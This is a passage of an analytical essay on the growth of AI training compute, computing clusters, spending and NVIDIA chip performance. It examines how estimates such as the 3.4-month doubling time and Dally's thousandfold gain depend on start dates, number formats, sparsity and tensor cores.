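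The starting date makes an even larger difference. Using 2017 instead of 2019, an alternative Alexander mentions, changes the result only slightly. But he also writes that the median wait for a change in a mysterious trend should equal the time since its last change. If Epoch AI is right, growth last changed when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, about 1.7 years before Alexander's essay of May 2026, so the median wait would also be about 1.7 years.

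| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of a change within two years, a = 1 | Chance of a change within two years, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% | 79% |

The rule does not indicate which way the trend will change. The last change was an acceleration, so even the 79 per cent in the bottom row is not the probability that growth will level off.

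## Records of training runs and computing clusters

Forecasts of AI's time horizon usually assume that the inputs to AI will keep growing. The best-documented input is physical compute, the number of operations performed in training. But estimates of its doubling time since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mostly because researchers have counted different training runs.

### The 3.4-month doubling time

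The first widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute*. OpenAI plotted 15 fairly well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. The record starts with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and peaks with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself and used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The fitted doubling time was 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI later found a doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012, close to Moore's law.

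OpenAI expected cost to end this growth eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

By 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs had stopped doubling every 3.4 months, but it grew much further afterwards. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, from 31 months earlier. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced about a 550-fold increase. Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, and an S-curve fitted to the record runs at that point could easily have had a ceiling close to GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released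 five years after GPT-3, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much.

Both the boom and the stall depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero. The doubling time is 3.4 months on a line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and about 8 months on a line from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. A line straight from AlexNet to Grok 4 has a doubling time of 5.1 months, or about fivefold growth a year.

### How to estimate the compute of a training run

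OpenAI used two methods to estimate training compute. The first counts operations. AlexNet, for example, went through 1.2 million training images 90 times and needed 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step counts as two FLOP, and training takes about three times as many operations as running the network, because it also traces each error back through the network. The product is 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

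The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed achieved. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Assuming 5.5 days and 33 per cent utilisation, the total is 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI published estimates by both methods for five systems, and the two results differ by at most about 40 per cent. OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three. Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their own estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two.

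When a developer publishes little, outsiders have to guess some of the factors. Suppose they know that a company trained a model on 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. If the run took 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation, the compute was 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it took 120 days at 50 per cent, the compute was 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that longer run used FP8, which doubles the H100's peak speed, the figure could be as high as 10²⁷ FLOP. These estimates differ by a factor of more than four even though the number of chips is known.

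Estimates from parameters and training tokens can be just as uncertain. If each number may be off by a factor of 1.5, their product may be off by a factor of 2.25. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so an estimate based on the total number of parameters can be many times too high.

Such errors distort a trend much less than they distort the estimate for a single model. Doubling every estimate leaves the growth rate unchanged, and independent errors partly cancel out. If only the last estimate in a six-year record were doubled, a line through the first and last points would show growth of 5.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Errors that drift over time distort the trend more. If utilisation rises by a factor of 1.1 a year while researchers assume a constant 33 per cent, their estimates based on chips and training time will grow about 10 per cent a year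 too slowly.

### Three eras, or one trend with a few giants

Sevilla and colleagues compiled data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They selected older systems using formal criteria but relied on their own judgement for those from 2020 onwards. They removed a few systems with exceptionally low compute for their time, fitted exponential trends on a logarithmic scale and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data 1,000 times. In each sample, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2.

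| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) |

The change around 2010 is clear, but the split between regular and large-scale systems is a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave roughly the same list. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

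A test of OpenAI's result using 31 systems from the same period, about twice as many as OpenAI had, gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's rate was therefore about right for those years despite the small sample, but it did not hold in the years that followed.

Extending the fit to February 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, even though the systems after December 2017, taken alone, have a doubling time of 4.5 months. The trend is steeper within each period than over the whole record because of a twentyfold drop between the two fitted lines, not a gradual slowdown. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹. A few unusually large systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, raise the end of the first line, and the later sample contains many ordinary-sized systems.

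Sevilla and colleagues prefer to explain this with two trends. In their fits, the training compute of regular-scale systems doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, which is practically no change. The doubling time for large-scale systems rose from 3.0 months to 8.7 months. The 3.0-month figure is based on only seven systems, and all the large-scale systems came from companies that had suddenly become willing to spend far more. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, which used more compute but was trained three years later.

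They suggest that the slower growth of the large systems may reflect the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets and unpublished models, or may just be noise. In 2022, Lohn and Musser still based a forecast of training costs on the old 3.4-month doubling time.

### What counts as a frontier run

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2024 with about three times as many compute estimates. It counts a model as notable if it appears in a highly cited paper, sets a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or is part of a widely used product. Frontier models are those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

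| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times (1.5 to 11.8) | 5.6 |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 |
| Frontier, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times (2.8 to 4.1) | 7.0 |
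| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 |

Two years of data give only a rough estimate of growth. The interval in the second row, 1.5 to 11.8, includes both near stagnation and faster growth than OpenAI found.

Training compute for language models grew almost as fast as in OpenAI's sample, probably for a similar reason. Language models began far below the largest systems of their day and caught up by about 2020, after which their growth slowed to the general rate. Epoch AI suggests that AI as a whole was also catching up before 2018, when experiments were small compared with the hardware that developers could have used. This fits OpenAI's own account that most results from 2012 to 2014 needed one to eight graphics chips. At that scale, a developer could increase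 compute tenfold by buying more chips, but beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but if it is right, the growth OpenAI measured was partly due to developers making fuller use of the hardware already available.

The two AlphaGo rows of the table differ because of two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These systems also affect the trend in record runs, meaning runs larger than every earlier one. AlphaGo Zero was so large that several later models no longer count as records when it is included. Sevilla and colleagues find nine record runs after 2016 without the two systems and seven with them. The doubling time is 7.5 months without them. With them, it is 8.5 months in the paper's table of results and a year in its text. Because of this sensitivity, Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record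 runs. Epoch AI's top-ten rule is less sensitive to a single very large run.

Epoch AI leaves out the AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That was unusual in 2017, but reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has since become an important part of training reasoning models. Applying the same reasoning today would exclude part of the training compute of leading models.

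For frontier models, an exponential with a break around 2018 fitted better than a plain exponential in every resampled version of the data. None of Epoch AI's candidate curves had a ceiling. Still, growth in training compute slowed after 2018 but did not keep slowing, whereas on a logistic curve it would have. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4-fold yearly growth for notable models from 2010 to September 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave fivefold yearly growth (90 per cent interval: fourfold to sixfold) for the five largest language models since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months.

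This figure differs from the roughly fourfold growth mostly because it covers the top five language models since 2020, while the fourfold figure covers the top ten models of any kind since 2018. The intervals of the two estimates overlap.

As a test, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which it estimates at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and to Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵. Fourfold or fivefold growth a year comes close to both estimates, but those rates come from data that include the two models, so the test is not a true hindcast. Data up to June 2020 alone would have given annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. Both ranges include the later estimates, but the range for Gemini Ultra spans a factor of about 15 after only three and a half years.

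### The missing runs of 2026

In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which was a year old. If the largest run had grown fivefold in that year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A chart of known runs would look the same whether nobody had trained a model that large or somebody had but hadn't published the details.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a far longer time horizon than Grok 4. Anthropic could have achieved this with better methods alone, but it seems more likely that the record is missing some of the largest training runs.

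To estimate the training compute of a closed model, outsiders need either the number of active parameters and training tokens, or the chips used, their number format, the running time and the utilisation. Leading developers rarely publish all the figures for either method. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models with enough information for an estimate, and says the true number of models well below the frontier could easily be four times higher. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run, which leaves out failed runs and experiments. If developers become more secretive as their runs get larger, a fit to the known runs will show a false slowdown.

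### The clusters behind the runs

Computing clusters are harder to hide than training runs, since they need buildings and power lines. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues gathered data on about 500 clusters from company announcements, existing lists and automated web searches. To be included, a cluster had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI and reach at least 1 per cent of the speed of the leading system when it opened. They fitted growth rates to the 57 clusters that started operating between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed when they opened.

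Below are the leading systems at either end of that period: Summit, at a US government laboratory, and xAI's Colossus.

| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, 2025 | Yearly growth between the two | Fitted yearly growth, top ten (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.93 times | 2.54 times (2.35 to 2.74) |
| Number of chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 1.38 times | 1.60 times (1.45 to 1.78) |
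| Peak speed per chip | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.40 times | 1.60 times (1.49 to 1.71) |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 1.66 times | 1.95 times (1.77 to 2.15) |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.78 times | 1.92 times (1.76 to 2.11) |

Every fitted rate is higher than the growth rate between successive leading systems, because Summit was well above the trend when the period began. Pilz and colleagues found several other large systems from 2017 and 2018 that were also above the trend. They started their fits in 2019 because their earlier data are too sparse, and they say that including older systems would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers. Growth rates fitted to cluster data are thus as sensitive to the start date as those fitted to records of training runs.

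The fits imply that power per chip, including servers and cooling, rose by about 22 per cent a year. Epoch AI, whose list of training runs goes back to 2011, finds that the power draw of each graphics chip rose by only a few per cent a year. According to both analyses, most of the growth in total power came from using more chips.

Company clusters grew in speed by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones. Counting each company cluster at its fastest speed in any format from 8 to 32 bits raises the growth to 3.0. Pilz and colleagues compared this with the speed that the largest training runs would have needed at 40 per cent utilisation, which grew 3.4-fold a year. The difference between 3.0 and 3.4 could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Throughout the period, the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest known runs required.

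The extrapolations from March 2025 have held up fairly well so far. The fitted rates implied that Colossus's successor would have the computing power of a little over 900,000 H100s by November 2026 and draw a little over 900 MW. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and says the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt. The forecast was therefore too low for computing power and about right for power draw. But a single leading system is weak evidence, and H100-equivalents are not a standard unit.

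Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The data include about 43 per cent of Meta's chips, under 4 per cent of the AI chips that Google designs for itself and none of Apple's. Costs are uncertain because large buyers negotiate discounts in private, but they expect 90 per cent of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true value. Missing a single very large cluster could noticeably shift the fits to the top ten.

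### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

If training compute grows fivefold a year and chips become 36 per cent faster each year, chip speed accounts for ln 1.36 / ln 5 = 0.307 / 1.609, or 19 per cent, of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If chips become 62 per cent faster each year, the share is 0.482 / 1.609, or 30 per cent. Both rates of chip improvement come from chip specifications, which the next section examines.

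The remaining 70 to 81 per cent comes from longer runs, better utilisation and more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Utilisation grew perhaps 1.1-fold a year. In the first two columns below, growth in the number of chips is calculated as the remainder. The last column combines the company clusters of Pilz and colleagues, counted at their fastest speed, with the same growth in training time.

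| Yearly growth and share of total | Chips 36% faster a year | Chips 62% faster a year | Company clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.36 times (19%) | 1.62 times (30%) | 1.65 times (35%) |
| Training time | 1.4 times (21%) | 1.4 times (21%) | 1.4 times (23%) |
| Utilisation | 1.1 times (6%) | 1.1 times (6%) | not included |
| Number of chips | 2.4 times (54%) | 2.0 times (43%) | 1.8 times (42%) |
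| Training compute | 5.0 times | 5.0 times | 4.2 times |

The number of chips is the largest factor in every column, accounting for roughly half the total. In the first two columns, its share also includes the errors in all the other estimates. Epoch AI's direct measurement gave a share of about 40 per cent for the ten largest models, and it found 48 per cent for the five largest. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised Epoch AI's estimate of yearly growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold, about as large a change as that from the first column to the second.

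Faster chips also tend to cost more, so dividing the growth in cluster speed between spending and speed per dollar gives a different result. In the cluster data of Pilz and colleagues, hardware cost grew 1.92-fold a year and speed 2.54-fold. Higher spending therefore accounts for 70 per cent of the growth in speed (ln 1.92 / ln 2.54), and more speed per dollar accounts for the rest.

### Spending

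*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in compute by this figure gives a 1.43-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1.49-fold for AI chips since 2023.

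If budgets stopped growing while this gain continued, training compute would double about every two years instead of every five months. That is roughly the rate OpenAI found for the decades before 2012.

Computing budgets have grown so far, but they depend on investors who may change their minds, and no fit to past runs can show whether the growth will continue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures cover all of the companies' computing, including the cost of serving customers.

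The largest developers' computing power has also been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs that grow fivefold a year therefore double each year relative to new supply. Epoch AI expects that once the top companies hold a much larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on total production, which money and electricity may limit.

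A halt in spending would take time to appear in the records, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A company that stopped ordering new ones today could still set records for training compute in 2028.

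## What chip specifications show about transistors, number formats and circuit design

Faster chips account for roughly a fifth to a third of the growth in training compute, depending on whether chip speed grows by 36 or 62 per cent a year. Both rates come from manufacturers' specifications, but NVIDIA's claims imply growth of more than 100 per cent a year. Chips have changed in several ways at once, and each estimate includes a different set of these changes.

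### A thousandfold gain in ten years

In August 2023 Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, presented a chart of the company's fastest chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, put the gain at a thousandfold in ten years, or one doubling a year. The chart labels every speed as INT8, but the operations changed along the way:

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Operations counted |
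|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | FP32 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16 on tensor cores |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | INT8 on tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | INT8 on tensor cores, sparse |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | INT8 or FP8 on tensor cores, sparse |

Dally divided the gain among four causes, whose factors multiply to 1,000, or about ten doublings:

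| Cause | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 10% |

On this account, more than three-quarters of the gain came from lower-precision number formats and circuits specialised for matrix multiplication. Smaller transistors contributed only slightly more than sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) did.

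### Why fewer bits save so much

Moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers saves a factor of 16, rather than 4, because of how multiplication works. As in long multiplication on paper, a circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. That takes 32² = 1,024 one-bit products for 32-bit numbers and 8² = 64 for 8-bit numbers, a sixteenth as many. An adder handles each position only once, so the circuitry it needs grows in proportion to the number of bits.

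Dally's slides list the energy, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the chip area of each operation in an older 45 nm manufacturing process.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
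| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | |
| Reading 32 bits from main memory | 640 | |

The square rule holds fairly well. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes 15.5 times the energy and 12.4 times the area of an 8-bit one, while for additions the ratios are 3.3 and 3.8. In floating-point formats, only the fraction and its leading 1 go through the multiplier, a total of 24 bits for FP32 and 11 for FP16. An FP32 multiplication takes 4.7 times the area of an FP16 one, close to the square of 24/11, which is 4.8, but only 3.4 times the energy.

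Matrix multiplication repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. In FP32, one multiplication and addition together use 4.6 picojoules. With 8-bit integers and a 32-bit total, which prevents overflow, they use 0.3 picojoules, 15 times less, and the circuit takes up 28 times less area. Dally's factor of 16 is therefore reasonable for the arithmetic. But the area and energy needed to store a number and move it around the chip fall only by a factor of four, so the gain for a whole chip depends on how much of its area and energy goes into arithmetic.

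A number format's accuracy depends on how its bits are laid out as well as how many it has. Dally compared the worst rounding errors of three 4-bit formats over the range from 1 to 15. The error was 33 per cent for integers, 13 per cent for a floating-point format with two exponent and two fraction bits, and 9 per cent for a format that stores logarithms. A logarithmic format makes multiplication easier by turning it into addition, but it makes addition harder. Such formats might make a given number of bits more useful, but they don't provide another saving like the one from cutting 32 bits to 8.

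### One instruction for many operations

Before a processor can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction, twenty times the energy of an FP16 multiplication and addition. A larger instruction spreads the overhead over more arithmetic:

| Instruction | Multiply-add pairs | Energy of the arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total energy |
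|---|---|---|---|
| Single FP16 multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four-element FP16 product | 4 | 6 | 83% |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 | 21% |
| INT8 matrix multiplication | about 530 | 160 | 16% |

The slides give the overhead of the first two instructions as 2,000 and 500 per cent of the arithmetic, but the 22 and 16 per cent they give for the other two seem to be shares of the total. The last column gives every overhead as a share of the total. The figure of 64 pairs is for the V100's tensor core, which multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices. The figure of 530 pairs is an estimate based on the energy used by 8-bit arithmetic.

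Including overhead, an FP16 multiply-add pair uses 31.5 picojoules on its own and 2.2 picojoules in the matrix instruction. That is a reduction by a factor of about 14, close to the factor of 12.5 that Dally attributes to complex instructions.

The same figures show that the gains from formats and instructions can't be cleanly separated. Moving from single FP32 multiply-adds, at 34.6 picojoules each with overhead, to the INT8 matrix instruction, at about 0.36, cuts the energy per multiply-add by a factor of nearly 100. If the format changes first, the energy falls only to 30.3 picojoules because nearly all of it is overhead. The format then accounts for a factor of 1.14 and the instruction for 85. If an equally large instruction for FP32 is introduced first, the instruction accounts for a factor of 7 and the format for 13. Any division of the gain into percentages, including Dally's 40 and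 37 per cent, therefore depends on the order chosen.

### Sparsity and smaller transistors

Many of the numbers in a trained model are close to zero, and a developer can set some of them to exactly zero without much effect on the results. Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to use these zeros to save work, provided that at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. The chip stores the other two values and their positions, and skips half the multiplications. This pattern, called structured sparsity, doubles the peak speed, but that figure includes the skipped multiplications. The chip performs no more multiplications per second than before, and a model without the required zeros runs no faster.

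The factor of 2.5 for the manufacturing process covers the step from 28 nm to 5 nm, the names of two generations of manufacturing technology. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) finds that the number of transistors per AI chip doubled every 2.9 years, reaching 80 billion in the H100. That is a factor of 11 over ten years, so the factor of 2.5 can't measure the growth in the number of transistors available to designers. Clock speeds in the paper's sample of 47 chips did not change significantly, and chips could not become much larger because manufacturing equipment cannot print a single piece of silicon (a die) bigger than 858 square millimetres.

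Much of what Dally credits to formats and instructions therefore depended on transistor scaling. Tensor cores use transistors more efficiently, but at 2012 density the H100's 80 billion transistors would have covered several thousand square millimetres. If transistors had not shrunk, designers would have had to remove other circuits to make room for tensor cores. The 13 per cent share is thus a poor guide to what would happen if transistor scaling stopped.

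### What the thousandfold figure counts

The gain looks quite different if one holds the type of operation constant. The next table compares the H100 with the K20X's 3.94 trillion FP32 operations per second, using the ten years or so between their releases:

| How one measures the H100 | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the K20X | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 without tensor cores | 67 | 17 times | 2.4 years |
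| TF32 on tensor cores | 495 | 126 times | 1.4 years |
| FP16 on tensor cores | 990 | 250 times | 1.2 years |
| INT8 or FP8 on tensor cores | 1,980 | 500 times | 1.1 years |
| INT8 or FP8 with sparsity | 4,000 | 1,000 times | 1.0 years |

The thousandfold figure comes from a company that sells the chips, and it is at the favourable end of this range. A customer whose model works with sparse 8-bit numbers can use the full speed. For training, the 250-fold gain in FP16 is a better measure, or the 500-fold gain where FP8 is accurate enough.

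The ten doublings can also be divided another way using the table. Ordinary FP32 speed accounts for a factor of 17, or 41 per cent of the doublings, the switch to 8-bit numbers on tensor cores for a factor of 30 (49 per cent), and sparsity for the remaining factor of 2 (10 per cent). Epoch AI similarly credits tensor cores and low-precision formats with about half the improvement in chips since the two were introduced. Dally attributes 77 per cent to formats and instructions, partly because he attributes so little to the manufacturing process.

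On the H100, moving from TF32 to FP16 doubles the speed, as does moving from FP16 to INT8. Each step halves the storage per number, so speed is inversely proportional to storage, not to its square. Moving from FP32 on ordinary circuits to TF32 on tensor cores raises the speed more, by a factor of 7.4. That gain comes from larger instructions and also from some of the reduction in multiplier size, because TF32 has only 10 fraction bits.

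This helps explain why The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication, reached a different conclusion based on an earlier version of Dally's talk. It attributed a factor of only 4 to precision, the ratio of 32 bits to 8, and a factor of 100 to architecture. Both accounts attribute a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process. Precision contributes 20 per cent of the doublings in The Next Platform's account and 40 per cent in Dally's, because Dally's figure reflects the resources needed to multiply numbers rather than just the number of bits. A specification sheet can't show which approach is right.

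All these speeds are peaks. NVIDIA calculates them from the chip's boost clock, a speed it can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. Dally's slides include measured results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first submission two and a half years earlier. Over the same period, better software made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maxima come from the same task, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7, slightly less than the 3.2-fold increase in peak FP16 speed, and the rest of the measured gain came from using the hardware better.

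A series that counts only one format can also mislead, by understating progress. NVIDIA's B200, announced in 2024, has a peak speed of 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, according to Epoch AI. Its 2025 successor, Blackwell Ultra, has a peak of 160 trillion. If Dally's chart counted only INT8 operations, it would show a fall of 96 per cent, to less than the A100 could do in 2020. NVIDIA had used the space for other formats, above all FP4, in which Blackwell Ultra reaches about 14,000 trillion operations per second. It had also cut back the 64-bit circuits that scientific simulations use, and AMD's leading chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's in that format.

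### Thirty or fifty-nine times

Published speed ratios can differ by a factor of two even for the same two number formats on the same chip. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI reported that the H100 is about 30 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32. On a later page, it reported 59 times, although the table on that page lists 2.0 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in INT8 and 6.7 × 10¹³ in FP32, a ratio of about 30.

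Sparsity almost certainly explains the difference. The 2023 study gives its figures for dense matrices, those without skipped zeros, and lists the INT8 speed more precisely as 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Doubling this for sparsity and dividing by 6.7 × 10¹³ gives 59. Epoch AI does not explain the difference, but no other combination of the published speeds gives 59 so exactly. The right figure for ordinary workloads is 30.

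The H100 also gains more from low precision than most chips do. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that, compared with FP32, chips were on average about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times as fast in FP16 on tensor cores and 13 times as fast in INT8. The later page, which compares fitted trends, gives about 6 times for TF32 and 11 times for FP16 on tensor cores.

### Two rates for the same chips

Epoch AI found that FP32 speed without tensor cores doubled every 2.3 years (90 per cent interval 2.1 to 2.6). It treats tensor cores and shorter number formats as one-off gains on top of this trend. On a logarithmic scale, transistor counts grew about 80 per cent as fast as FP32 speed, so having more transistors could explain most of the trend. A more recent Epoch AI estimate for FP16 is growth of 36 per cent a year, which also means doubling every 2.3 years.

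*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Del Sozzo, Thompson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports much faster rates. Across 102 NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs) from 2007 to 2025, FP16 speed grew by 62 per cent a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and FP32 speed doubled every 1.67 years. For the fastest chip of each year, FP16 speed doubled every 1.32 years.

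Del Sozzo and colleagues name two reasons for the gap. Epoch AI includes about 170 devices from many manufacturers, some of them rarely used for AI, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues include only the dominant product line. Epoch AI also puts tensor cores in a separate series, while they switch to tensor-core speeds once a chip has them. They argue that ordinary circuits and tensor cores compete for the same space on the chip and so belong in one series. For chips from before 2016, which had no FP16 circuits, they use the FP32 speed. Their FP16 series therefore uses FP32 speeds at first, ordinary FP16 speeds from 2016 and tensor-core speeds from 2017. Their FP32 series counts TF32 on tensor cores as FP32 from 2020.

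A rough calculation suggests that the treatment of tensor cores matters more than the choice of chips. The record of Del Sozzo and colleagues rises from 0.35 trillion FLOP/s in 2007 to 2,250 trillion in 2025, which is 12.7 doublings in 18 years, or one every 1.42 years. Epoch AI gives the last chip's FP32 speed without tensor cores as 80 trillion FLOP/s. With that figure as the endpoint, the same two NVIDIA chips show only 7.8 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. The two studies therefore agree quite well when tensor cores are excluded.

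Neither rate describes progress among chips that already have tensor cores and use the same number format. Between the V100 of June 2017 and the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip of August 2025, FP16 speed on tensor cores rose 18-fold, from 125 to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. It grew about 43 per cent a year, doubling every two years. But the B300 consists of two large dies that work as one chip, so speed per die rose only ninefold, doubling every 2.6 years.

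Epoch AI's estimate of growth in chip speed for the largest training runs is higher when the record starts in 2017 than when it starts in 2018. The jump to tensor cores probably explains this too, since the V100 came out in between. AMD made the same jump later. Its best chip of 2017 had no matrix circuits and only a fifth of the V100's FP16 speed, but by 2025 AMD was 12 per cent ahead. Its FP16 speed doubled every 1.2 years over that period, but some of that growth was catching up, so the rate cannot continue once AMD has caught up.

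The fastest published rates come from "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch AI takes his original claim to be a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. In 2024 Huang presented a version with a thousandfold gain in eight years, a doubling time of 0.8 years. This version compares the P100's 19 trillion FP16 operations per second with a Blackwell chip's 20,000 trillion sparse FP4 operations per second. Removing a factor of 2 for sparsity and 4 for the shorter number format leaves a gain of about 130, part of which comes from the introduction of tensor cores and Blackwell's second die.

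A forecast depends partly on whether such steps can be repeated. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, to 16, 8 and 4, and after FP4 only two more are possible in principle, to 2 bits and 1. Each format is like one S-curve in a series in which the next curve is easy to identify but few remain. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they report will continue, because shorter formats and multiple dies may soon bring diminishing returns.

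One such step, from FP16 to FP4, is still partly available. The B300 is 6.2 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, more than the factor of 4 expected from the number of bits, because NVIDIA gave FP4 extra circuits. If developers could move all their training from FP16 to FP4, the speedup would equal about five years of progress at a two-year doubling time. Training experiments would have to test whether the resulting models are good enough. A forecast that includes this gain should add it once, not build it into the yearly growth rate.

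### Speed per watt and per dollar

A faster chip is less of an improvement if it needs more electricity or costs more. The following official figures for NVIDIA's leading chips are all for FP16 on tensor cores without sparsity:

| Chip | Year | Trillion FLOP/s | Power (watts) | Trillion FLOP/s per watt | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
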